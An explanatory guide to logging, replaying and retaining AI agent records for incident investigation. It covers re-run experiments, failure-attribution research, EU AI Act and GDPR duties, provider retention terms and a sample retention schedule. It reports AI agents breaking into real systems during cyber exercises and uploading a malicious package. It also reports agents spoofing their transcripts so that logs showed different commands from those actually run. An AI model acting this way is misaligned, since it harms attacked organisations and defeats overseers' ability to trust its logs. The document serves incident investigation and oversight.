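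September's list went out because that email also scored 0.04, below the threshold of 0.05 at the time. The company lowered the threshold to 0.02 on 1 November. Without a record of the old threshold, the guardrail would seem to have treated two similar emails differently for no reason.

Engineers can check this explanation by rerunning version 3.2 on the stored input. If it returns 0.04, they can add a sentence to the manager's message saying that the auditor may receive the list. If the score then drops to 0.004, the missing information caused the block, and the company should add the auditor to the approved recipients and leave the threshold unchanged. A language-model guardrail may not return the same score every time, so engineers should run both tests several times. If the guardrail is a fixed rule, they only need to find the line that matched.

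The guardrail's stated reason is weaker evidence than this test, because a language model can write a plausible reason that had little effect on its score.

### How Anthropic revised its explanation

Engineers can test an agent similarly by restarting it from a point in its log with something changed. Anthropic did this after Claude broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises, and the results changed Anthropic's explanation of the break-ins.

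When Anthropic examined the incidents in July 2026, it relied largely on the models' written reasoning. The instructions had wrongly told the models that they had no internet access, and for most of each run they described the real systems they reached as being part of the exercise. Anthropic concluded that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure (a fault in the models' own conduct). It was encouraged that its newest model had stopped after recognising a real company.

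In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on Claude's statements. It now considered the models misaligned because they interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and were willing to cause harm to finish a task.

In one test, researchers showed separate copies of Claude Mythos 5 each tool result from the model's original run by itself and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be real, but during the run the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real in only 1% of its actions. Mythos 5 could therefore recognise the evidence as real, but it read it differently during the task.

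The researchers also paused the log at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to uploading a malicious package, it acknowledged this in up to 88% of answers. By the time it published the package, the share was near zero. But the answers are poor evidence of what the model believed, because they depended on how the researchers asked. When they described the question as a private note that the operators wouldn't read, the share that acknowledged harm rose from 13% to 27%.

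Anthropic then looked for unstated doubts with a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, the tool's output indicated that the surroundings were real. The tool can make things up, so Anthropic treats this as weak evidence.

The re-runs tested what would have changed the models' behaviour. Researchers cut each log off near an important decision, edited the text before it, and had the model continue many times. When a re-run needed several more steps, another Claude model simulated the tools' replies.

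| Model | Change to the log | What happened in the re-runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the internet was real | The model said the target might be real in 88% of re-runs, up from 11%, but still acted outside its test environment in about 45%, as before |
| Mythos 5 | Stated outright that the host was on the public internet | It never uploaded the package by the original route, but looked for a simulated alternative in 22% |
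| Mythos 5 | Reminded it which systems were in scope | It stopped in 90% if the reminder came last, and in 40% if three more turns followed |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a registration record showing a real business | It accessed the company's site in 67%, compared with 69% without the change |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice that access was not permitted | It accessed the site in 23%, mostly just to read |
| Opus 4.7 | Added an operator's note prohibiting access | It never accessed the site |
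| Internal research model | None | It stopped within ten actions in 5.5% |
| Internal research model | Replaced the real company's name with an invented one | It never stopped |

Opus 4.7 already described the company as real in its reasoning, so further proof made no difference, but it mostly held back once the log made clear that it had no permission. The results for Mythos 5 are harder to interpret. Signs that the internet was real changed what it wrote but not what it did, so its stated belief in a simulation probably wasn't the main reason it continued. The scope reminder also lost much of its effect after the model had acted for a few turns, which matters for operations teams that rely on one instruction at the start of a long run.

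The internal model stopped by itself in the original run, which was the encouraging part of the July account, but it rarely did so when Anthropic replayed that moment. If every ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have stopped within 100 actions about 43% of the time ($1 - 0.945^{10}$). If its decisions were strongly correlated, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

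Anthropic also found no single cause in the models' training. Each edited log still contained the model's earlier harmful actions, which may have led it to continue. Language models graded most of the results, so Anthropic has more confidence in differences between conditions than in any single percentage.

Anthropic says it has the most trust in the models' reasoning and answers, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. The re-runs seem more useful for preventing a repeat, since they show which changes alter a model's behavior. For example, Anthropic changed the internal model's instructions to let it end an impossible task without penalty. The model then always gave up within four turns of finding that its target had disappeared.

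### Finding the step where a run went wrong

Anthropic knew which actions had done the damage. But an investigator who knows only that a long run ended with the wrong result must first find the step that caused it, and language models cannot yet do this reliably.

In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models the transcripts of failed runs and asked for the earliest step whose error caused the failure. Five recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic found that step in 43% to 52% of transcripts that averaged 9 steps, and in 25% to 39% of transcripts that averaged 29. They identified the responsible agent more often, in 57% to 82% of the longer transcripts. The scores on the longer transcripts are all multiples of 1/28, which suggests that only 28 runs were tested. The best result for finding the step would then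 be 11 out of 28, with a 95% interval of 24% to 58%.

Later steps can look more suspicious than the one that caused the failure because they inherit its mistake, as *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) points out. In the refund example from the beginning, the mistake was in the policy agent's earlier answer, though the rejected call looked more suspicious. Filtering out irrelevant steps before looking for the cause helps somewhat. The best method in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) does this and finds the faulty step 50% of the time.

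In very long logs, a model tends to settle on a plausible cause before it has read enough. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (Raj, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 50 failed runs with a median length of 286,000 tokens (word fragments). Claude Opus 4.8 had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.47 out of 1. Asking it three more times to challenge its answer and look for unread evidence raised the score to 0.61, while asking it only to reconsider gave 0.48. On short logs, where the model had already read most of the evidence, further questioning often made it abandon a correct answer.

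Accuracy scores can also mislead. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) found that a rule that always names the last step as the point of failure, without reading the run, was right 67% to 96% of the time in its data. The rule did well because most failures were omissions, where the agent gave up before finishing the job, and the labels placed the failure at the point where it gave up.

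The researchers then looked for the earliest change to the database after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right result. Only 66 of the 596 failures had such a step. A company investigating an incident may therefore find no single step that caused it. The customer deletion has a clear point of no return at step 14, but the agent's mistake may have come earlier, when it misread the request.

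A larger log doesn't necessarily make it possible to explain a decision or reconstruct an incident. In their survey, Wang and colleagues argue that whether evidence is sufficient depends on the question being asked. They also point out that reading a log can identify a plausible cause, but a re-run is needed to establish that changing it would have changed the outcome.

### What to store so that a run can be repeated

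To restart an agent from a chosen step, engineers need the following:

- The exact model version, and continued access to it. A name that the provider can later point to a newer model isn't enough.
- The settings, including the system instructions, the tool definitions, the level of reasoning effort and any setting that controls randomness.
- The full context at that step, exactly as the model received it. In long runs, the software may replace older messages with a summary. After one such summary in the Mythos 5 run, the share of answers acknowledging real-world impact jumped from near zero to about 40%, so restoring the original messages instead could give a different result.
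- The tools' results, word for word.
- A copy of the files and databases, if the agent is to continue for more than one step.

The investigators of the Hugging Face incident lacked several of these. Wijk and colleagues could not query the internal model that made up about 95% of the agents, and OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't either. The transcripts didn't record when individual actions happened, so the investigators had to estimate the times. Most transcripts were also missing some activity, partly because the agents' working environments had been reset.

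Some of the tool results were false. The agents had found a way to make a transcript show one command while the system ran another, and at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained such substitutions. In one test, the transcript showed a command that should have printed "REAL", but the result was "SPOOFTEST". The investigators found small, obvious cases but couldn't rule out subtler ones. A re-run based on a falsified result would start from events that never happened, so engineers should first compare the transcript with an independent log.

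Suppose engineers want to know why the operations agent deleted 52 customers when the manager had asked for 40. They restart it 50 times from just after the count query, and stop each run as soon as it proposes a command. If it proposes the same deletion 45 times, the original mistake wasn't a fluke. They then add a line to the query's result showing that 12 of the accounts have paid invoices, and restart it another 50 times. If it now proposes the deletion only 3 times, the agent lacked information, and a more detailed query could prevent the mistake. If it still proposes the deletion 44 times, the agent is ignoring the evidence, and the company should rely on a guardrail.

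A handful of re-runs is not enough to detect rare behaviour. If the internal research model had a 5.5% chance of stopping on each run, there would be about a 32% chance ($0.945^{20}$) that it never stopped in 20 re-runs.

### Outside investigators and the demand for logs

A company's explanation of its own incident is more convincing if outsiders can check it. OpenAI let Wijk and colleagues (two METR staff members and Redwood Research's chief scientist) work on its premises for six days to examine the Hugging Face incident. They took no payment and agreed with OpenAI in advance on seven questions, which covered the agents' actions and reasoning but not OpenAI's safeguards.

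The investigation, originally planned for two days, improved considerably when the investigators got more data. They started with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On their third visit they received 1,196, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board, and they revised their report substantially. They then tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to transcripts, and estimated from this that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Any investigator who receives a selection of logs can use this check to estimate how much is missing.

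Even so, they couldn't read most of the material themselves. They spent about $400,000 in computing credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol analyse it, and found that the model made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. It had also taken part in the attack, so they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

Representative Casar considers this access inadequate. In his September letter demanding OpenAI's logs, he objected that giving "hand-picked investigators six days of supervised access" was not public release. He also noted that the investigators couldn't examine the message boards agents had used since May, or what happened after 13 July. His questions that remain unanswered include how often OpenAI's models had reached the internet without permission, and what happened to the passwords and data the models took.

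Anthropic's change of mind strengthens the case for releasing logs. Its July explanation was sincere but too generous to its models, and outsiders with the transcripts could have challenged it sooner. Anthropic has since published the Mythos 5 transcript so others can build on its analysis.

There are also good reasons to redact. Anthropic withheld its other transcripts to protect the organisations Claude had attacked. A raw transcript of a break-in can contain working passwords, personal data and instructions for repeating the attack. Protecting commercial secrets is a weaker reason, because companies can use it as a pretext to hide embarrassing facts.

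Under its agreement with the investigators, OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, but the investigators could say whether anything important was missing. They reported one notable removal, which concerned how the main model was trained and used.

Anthropic's terms with METR have varied. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), the reviewers saw only Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication altogether, though it removed nothing. METR had much more access for a later study of how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other AI developers. METR was free to disclose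 the removals, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers can at least tell which conclusions they have to take on trust.

Anthropic agreed in September to give METR eight weeks, with an option to extend, to investigate the cybersecurity incidents. Employees may share confidential information with METR, and it can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. This is better than the fixed window at OpenAI because an investigator can look for earlier signs of the same behaviour.

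Publicly releasing the full logs would be hard to justify for most incidents, but a company can give an independent investigator the unredacted logs and publish a version that marks and explains every redaction. It can also answer many questions without releasing any transcripts, including several of Casar's that require only counts or dates.

The same approach works for smaller incidents. The operations agent deleted the accounts of 12 paying customers. If one of them asks for an explanation, the company can share the log entry and the decision record with other customers' details removed. To let the customer check that the rest is unaltered, the software can hash each field separately, with its own random value, when it writes the entry. The company then reveals the fields the customer may see, along with their random values, and gives only the hashes of the others. The customer can recompute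 the entry's hash from these and compare it with the one the company lodged at the time.

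## How long to keep logs and who may read them

An agent's log contains much of what the agent read. For the operations agent, that includes emails, source code, passwords left in a settings file, and customer details. A thief who copied the log would have all of this without breaking into the original systems, and each extra month of stored logs makes a leak more harmful.

Deleting records early can also do harm, because companies discover some breaches late. OpenAI took 54 days to document the Medicare breach, and Anthropic didn't find its January incident until August. If Anthropic had deleted transcripts after six months, the evidence would have disappeared in July, unless someone had stopped the deletion when its review began on July 23.

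A company's past delays in discovering breaches are a biased guide to how long it should keep logs. If it deletes its logs after six months, it can't use them to discover a breach that goes unnoticed for seven months, so its past discoveries will make six months look long enough.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires some companies to keep logs for a minimum period, but the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits how much personal data a company may keep and for how long.

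*Article 12* of the EU AI Act sets the basic logging duty, which is that a high-risk AI system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. High-risk systems include those for certain sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and AI in some regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, a copy of the same article with the current dates, gives the purposes the logs must serve. They must help to identify risks and substantial changes to the system, help its provider monitor it after sale, and help the organisation using it monitor its operation. The article lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match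 and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the provider has to work out which events matter. An agent's tool calls would be hard to leave out, but the article doesn't mention them.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that when people and AI share high-risk work, logs should cover roles and oversight as well as inputs, outputs and tool calls, because many failures come from unclear roles or from oversight that nobody exercised. The operations agent's requester, approval and override fields would supply part of this information.

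Two further articles set the retention period. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces the rule for providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their name. The European Commission's *Article 26* has the rule for deployers, the organisations that use it. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law sets a different period. Financial institutions keep these logs with the records that financial law requires.

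None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. A system already in use by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, so a company that often rebuilds its agent may not keep the exemption for long. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed.

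The GDPR already limits a company to processing the personal data necessary for its purpose (data minimisation), and forbids keeping that data in a form that identifies people for longer than the purpose requires (storage limitation). It doesn't set a number of days for logs, so the company has to justify its own. The company could explain that customers can take up to a year to notice a wrong deletion, and that it needs the logged command to correct the mistake. This is a stronger justification than "We might need it one day."

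The AI Act's six-month minimum applies unless data protection law provides otherwise. It also doesn't justify keeping everything an agent reads, because a company can record each event without keeping the full text of every email involved.

Ordinary security advice is stricter still. Finland's cyber security centre, NCSC-FI, advises against logging passwords, even encrypted ones, as well as access keys, sensitive personal data and the content of people's communications. The company could hardly keep communications out of an agent's logs entirely, because the user's request is itself a communication. It can still apply the advice to the general log that many engineers read, and keep requests and emails in a separate store with tighter access.

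### Agents outside the AI Act's logging duties

Most operations and coding agents probably fall outside these duties, because restarting servers or writing software for a company is not by itself a high-risk use. The Act does cover safety components in critical digital infrastructure, which could include an agent that runs that infrastructure. However, the Digital Omnibus narrows the term to exclude systems intended only for automation, convenience or more efficient service.

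The operations agent would become high-risk, and so come under the rules, if the company had it rank job applicants or evaluate staff. The rules don't exempt agents, and the Digital Omnibus lists "Agentic AI" among the technologies that official assessors may need to examine.

Article 2 of the Act also excludes research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The agents in the Hugging Face and Anthropic incidents were undergoing internal company tests, so Article 12 would probably not have required logs of those runs even if it had been in force. People who use an agent for private purposes have no deployer duties.

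The GDPR still applies to an agent outside the AI Act if the agent handles personal data and the company is otherwise subject to the GDPR. Other laws may also apply. For example, the rules in Springlex's *Article 12 Logging* (2024) require EU financial firms to protect their logs and set a retention period for them, whether or not AI is involved.

### Two unfinished standards

Companies that want more detail than the AI Act provides can look to two standards, but neither was final in early December 2026. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on AI logging, and prEN 18229-1 is a European one that builds on it. According to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026), the international standard supplies the technical foundation, and the European one connects it to the Act.

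ISO/IEC 24970 reached its final draft in the spring, and StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* still lists it at that stage. ISO/IEC's 2025 draft, *Artificial intelligence*, lets normal operation, automated monitoring and human oversight each trigger a log entry, and it bases the choice of events to log on the level of risk. It requires the system's documentation to cover retention policies, privacy-related limits, and what happens when log storage is full.

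According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association, the draft also requires each organisation to have rules on who can read, write or delete logs. An organisation may share logs with outsiders only if it has permission and can guarantee secure storage and later deletion. Only logs with a regulatory or legal purpose need long-term storage.

CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (prEN 18229-1) has been out for formal comment since 28 May 2026. Publication is planned for 30 May 2027, about six months before the first logging duties apply. Following the standard will create a legal presumption of compliance only once the EU cites it in its Official Journal.

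Under this draft, if a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, the provider must keep the logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. For stolen personal data, that could take much longer than six months. The rule may change before publication, but it is sensible for any agent because it ties the retention period to how long the harm takes to discover.

### What the model providers keep

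A company that uses a model through a provider's API doesn't control every copy of its agent's data. The provider may keep prompts and responses to detect misuse, and some services also store the agent's saved state.

OpenAI keeps misuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, or longer if the law requires it or the company needs them to prevent harm. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires at least 30 days' retention for its most capable models, the Fable and Mythos series, from 9 June 2026. The rule applies even when customers use these models through another company's cloud. On Amazon Bedrock, for example, customers can't use such models until they allow AWS to retain data and share it with the model's provider.

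The table shows the terms for business customers as of November 2026. The Anthropic rows come from Anthropic's *Covered Models*.

| Service | Default retention | Zero retention |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Responses interface | Monitoring logs for up to 30 days; stored responses for at least 30 days | Available if OpenAI approves the customer |
| OpenAI, Agents interface | Monitoring logs for 30 days; saved state until the customer deletes it | Not available |
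| Anthropic, Fable models | At least 30 days | Temporary option for eligible customers' internal applications |
| Anthropic, Mythos models | At least 30 days | Not offered |
| Anthropic, other models | Set by the customer's agreement | Available to eligible customers |

A customer with a zero-retention contract can therefore still leave data with OpenAI by using the Agents interface. Tools run by other companies follow those companies' retention policies. Zero-retention contracts also don't cover consumer accounts, as Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) points out, so an employee who pastes a transcript into a personal ChatGPT account creates a copy without that protection.

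Zero retention makes it harder for the provider to notice misuse that develops over several requests. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that its existing checks under these contracts judge each interaction separately. They could miss a person who asks about a flaw in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. They could also miss an agent that continues after someone has told it to stop, if the instruction and the action are in different requests. Anthropic wrote in August that retention was "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests", according to Axios.

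Both companies are now trying to monitor activity across requests without holding readable data. With OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, the customer keeps the content in its own storage, and an automated system looks for patterns across related interactions. If the system finds a risk, OpenAI's staff receive the category and severity but not the text. The customer then has to investigate, because OpenAI's staff can't check whether the alert was right unless the customer shares the content.

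Anthropic is introducing its version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in phases from autumn 2026, and it also lets customers hold the data. CX Today's headline *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* goes further than the terms, which in November still set a default retention period of 30 days. OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from a customer for particular models, after written notice, if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks.

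Under a zero-retention contract, the company can still keep its own logs, but the provider keeps no copy to check them against. Dai and colleagues' comparison with the provider's stored model calls would then be impossible. Under default terms, the company has about 30 days to download the provider's copy. OpenAI also keeps its compliance logs for business customers for only 30 days and can't recover them afterwards, so a customer that wants them for longer has to export them continuously.

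### Storing less, and what it costs an investigator

The company can make its own log less sensitive in several ways. Each would have affected the investigation of the 52 deleted customer accounts differently.

| Method | What the log contains | What the investigator loses |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata only | Time, tool, duration and row count | The request for 40 accounts and the condition that selected 52 |
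| Redaction before storage | Text without passwords or names | Any removed detail that turns out to matter |
| Reversible pseudonyms | Codes such as "Customer 4471" | The fact that "Greatest Hits" contains "test", until someone reveals the name |
| Encryption with two-person access | Everything, but unreadable to one person | Time, while a second person approves |
| Aggregate summaries | Counts and descriptions of common tasks | The run itself |

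Keeping only metadata also makes replay impossible for any guardrail that needs the request or the command.

Redaction works best for secrets, because an investigator seldom needs to read a password. Redaction software searches each entry for card numbers, keys and similar patterns and removes them before writing the entry to the log. It will miss some secrets, such as the login token that OpenAI's agent split in two.

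Removing too much from a log can hide a link between systems. If the logging software replaced every credential with the word "removed", investigators would lose clues like the Hugging Face credentials that OpenAI found among its agents' files. The software can instead write "Hugging Face key, fingerprint 81af", where the fingerprint is a hash of the credential calculated with a secret key. Investigators can then see that the same credential appears in two places without being able to use it.

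Redaction also changes the text that a guardrail receives in replay. An email that a guardrail blocked for containing a password might pass once the password is removed. Replacing real secrets with invented ones in the same format reduces this problem.

With reversible pseudonyms, the software replaces each name with a code and stores the list matching codes to names separately. An investigator can then follow one customer through many runs and ask the keeper of the list for the name if necessary. Pseudonyms protect people less well in free text, where a phrase like "the finance chief who joined in May" identifies someone without a name. The data also remains personal data under the GDPR for a company that can reverse the codes.

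For two-person access, the software encrypts each run with a key and divides the key among several people. Shamir's secret sharing is a standard way to do this. To let any two of four people recover a key $K$, the software picks a random number $a$ and gives each person one point on the line

$$f(x) = K + ax$$

Suppose $K = 7$ and $a = 3$. The first person receives the point (1, 10) and the second receives (2, 13). Together they can work out that the line rises by 3 at each step, so $K$, its value at $x = 0$, is 7. Either person alone has only one point, and a line through that point could have any value at $x = 0$. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which one point reveals nothing about the key.

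This method preserves all the evidence, so its main drawback is delay. At two in the morning, an engineer might wait an hour for a second key holder, so the engineer should be able to read the metadata and pause the agent without one. Live guardrails must check the text before the software encrypts it, and later automated reviews need a restricted program that can decrypt the text without showing it to staff.

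Anthropic's Clio, for example, produces aggregate summaries. A language model summarises each conversation without identifying details, and the system groups similar summaries and discards groups that are too small. Analysts read descriptions of the remaining groups. A company could use such a tool to notice that its agent has begun sending many more emails to outsiders. Discarding small groups protects individuals but also hides rare breaches, such as Anthropic's first three incidents, which involved only six runs.

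The company can combine these methods by redacting secrets, using pseudonyms in the general log, and encrypting the full text. Aggregate summaries are useful once the full text is gone.

Deletion also must not break the hash chain that protects the log. If the software computes the chain directly from the text, deleting an old email makes the chain fail its check. The software can avoid this by building the chain from the separate field hashes that let a customer check a redacted entry. It can then delete a field's text and random value but keep the hash. The chain still passes, and without the random value nobody can test guesses about the deleted text against the hash. Backups need the same deletion date, or an encryption key that the company destroys on that date.

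### A retention schedule for the operations agent

The full content of a tool call, including the messages and results around it, might take up 20 kilobytes. At 200,000 calls a month, logs would grow by about 4 gigabytes a month, or 52 gigabytes over 13 months. Even at ten cents a gigabyte, storing all of it would cost about $5 a month, so privacy is a much stronger reason than cost to limit retention here.

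The schedule below assumes that the agent is not a high-risk system. The periods are starting points, and the company should write down its reason for each.

| Records | Keep for | Who can read them |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords, keys and card numbers | Do not store; keep only a fingerprint | Nobody |
| Full content of ordinary runs | 120 days | Two authorised people together |
| Full content of runs with a guardrail flag or a severe action | 13 months | Two authorised people together |
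| Entry for every tool call, with names as codes | 13 months | On-call engineers and the security team |
| Labelled actions for testing guardrails, with invented names | While the guardrail is in use, with a yearly review | Guardrail engineers |
| Records under a legal hold | Until the hold ends | Investigators and lawyers |
| Record of who read the logs | 2 years | The privacy officer |
| Metrics and lodged hashes | Indefinitely | Any employee who needs them |

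Keeping logs for 120 days would have covered the delays in discovering the Hugging Face and Medicare breaches and Anthropic's first three incidents. Keeping them for thirteen months would also have covered the January incident, and it gives the company a month to look into mistakes found in a yearly audit.

The company keeps the full content of severe actions, such as deletions and emails with customer data, for 13 months, whether or not a guardrail flagged them. If it kept only flagged actions that long, it would first delete the context for breaches the guardrail missed, which are the ones most likely to be discovered late.

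If a tenth of calls belong to runs with a flag or a severe action, the company will hold the full content of about 980,000 calls at any time, compared with 2.6 million if it kept everything for 13 months. The schedule saves about $3 a month in storage, but its main benefit is that a thief would find the full content of 62% fewer calls.

If someone discovered a breach in an ordinary run after, say, seven months, the company would still have the command, the destination, the requester's code and the guardrail's score and verdict. It could search for suspicious web addresses, as Anthropic did in the first stage of its wider review. But it could no longer read the agent's reasoning, rerun the guardrail on its exact input, or find out whose information the agent had read. A company whose agents can reach the open internet should probably keep full logs of ordinary runs for longer than 120 days,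 because it can't list in advance which of its agents' actions are severe.

For a high-risk system, keeping these records for only 120 days could breach the six-month minimum, depending on which of them count as automatically generated logs. The simplest solution is to extend the retention period in that row to at least six months.

### Stopping deletion when a dispute begins

A legal hold is an order to stop deleting records that may matter to an investigation or a legal claim. The company should issue one as soon as it expects a dispute, without waiting for a formal letter. The GDPR's right to have data erased does not apply to records needed for legal claims.

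Suppose one of the 12 customers whose accounts the agent deleted on 3 November complains on 24 November. By default, the provider could delete its copies of the 3 November model calls as early as 3 December, so the company has nine days to download them. It should do so the day the complaint arrives, and also ask the email contractor to preserve its records.

The hold should cover run 8831, other runs in which the same version of the agent deleted accounts, the matching decision records, and the database's own log. Holding every log would be simpler, but it would keep thousands of uninvolved people's data for as long as the dispute lasts. The security team should copy the records to a separate store that the deletion program can't reach, and review the hold every 90 days. A critical alert should start a temporary hold automatically.

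Regulators can also order a company to keep records. Under the Digital Omnibus, the EU's AI Office can require this of the companies it supervises directly and can fine those that refuse. The office has up to five years after an infringement to use its powers, so an order may come long after a company has routinely deleted the records. A company that followed a written deletion schedule can at least show that it deleted them on the planned date and not in response to the inquiry.

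### Keeping the log from becoming staff surveillance

Agent logs also record what the agent's users do. The operations log shows when the support manager was working, what she asked for and how often she had to correct herself. Her own manager could easily use that to measure her performance, although the company collected it for security.

Article 26 requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. National employment law may still apply to agents that are not high-risk. In Germany, for instance, works councils have a say over technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. An AI system used to evaluate staff from the agent's logs could itself be high-risk, even though the operations agent is not.

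The company should tell employees what it records, why, and for how long. It should also forbid the use of agent logs in routine performance reviews and block searches by employee name outside an approved investigation. Employees who expect the logs to be used against them may hide the agent's near misses or run the same commands through a personal account, and the company would lose the records it needs to improve its guardrails.

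### Recording who reads the logs

Someone with legitimate access to the logs can still misuse it. Each time a person opens a run, the software should record the reader, the time, the reason, the second person's approval, and any search or export. Readers shouldn't be able to edit this record. The privacy officer can check a few entries each week against the stated reasons, and receive an alert if one person opens, say, more than 20 runs in a day.

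According to the security vendor JetStream Security's *AI Advisory*, Anthropic uses similar controls for the customer data it retains. Only a small group of approved reviewers can read flagged data, their tools prevent downloads, and each access is logged in a record that can't be altered.

Language models that review transcripts should appear in the same record, since they can read far more than any employee. Sending transcripts to a model provider may also create another copy, which the provider could keep for 30 days. If the company sends transcripts on day 119, that copy could outlast the original by about a month. The company should remove names and secrets before sending transcripts, or use a model that runs on its own servers.
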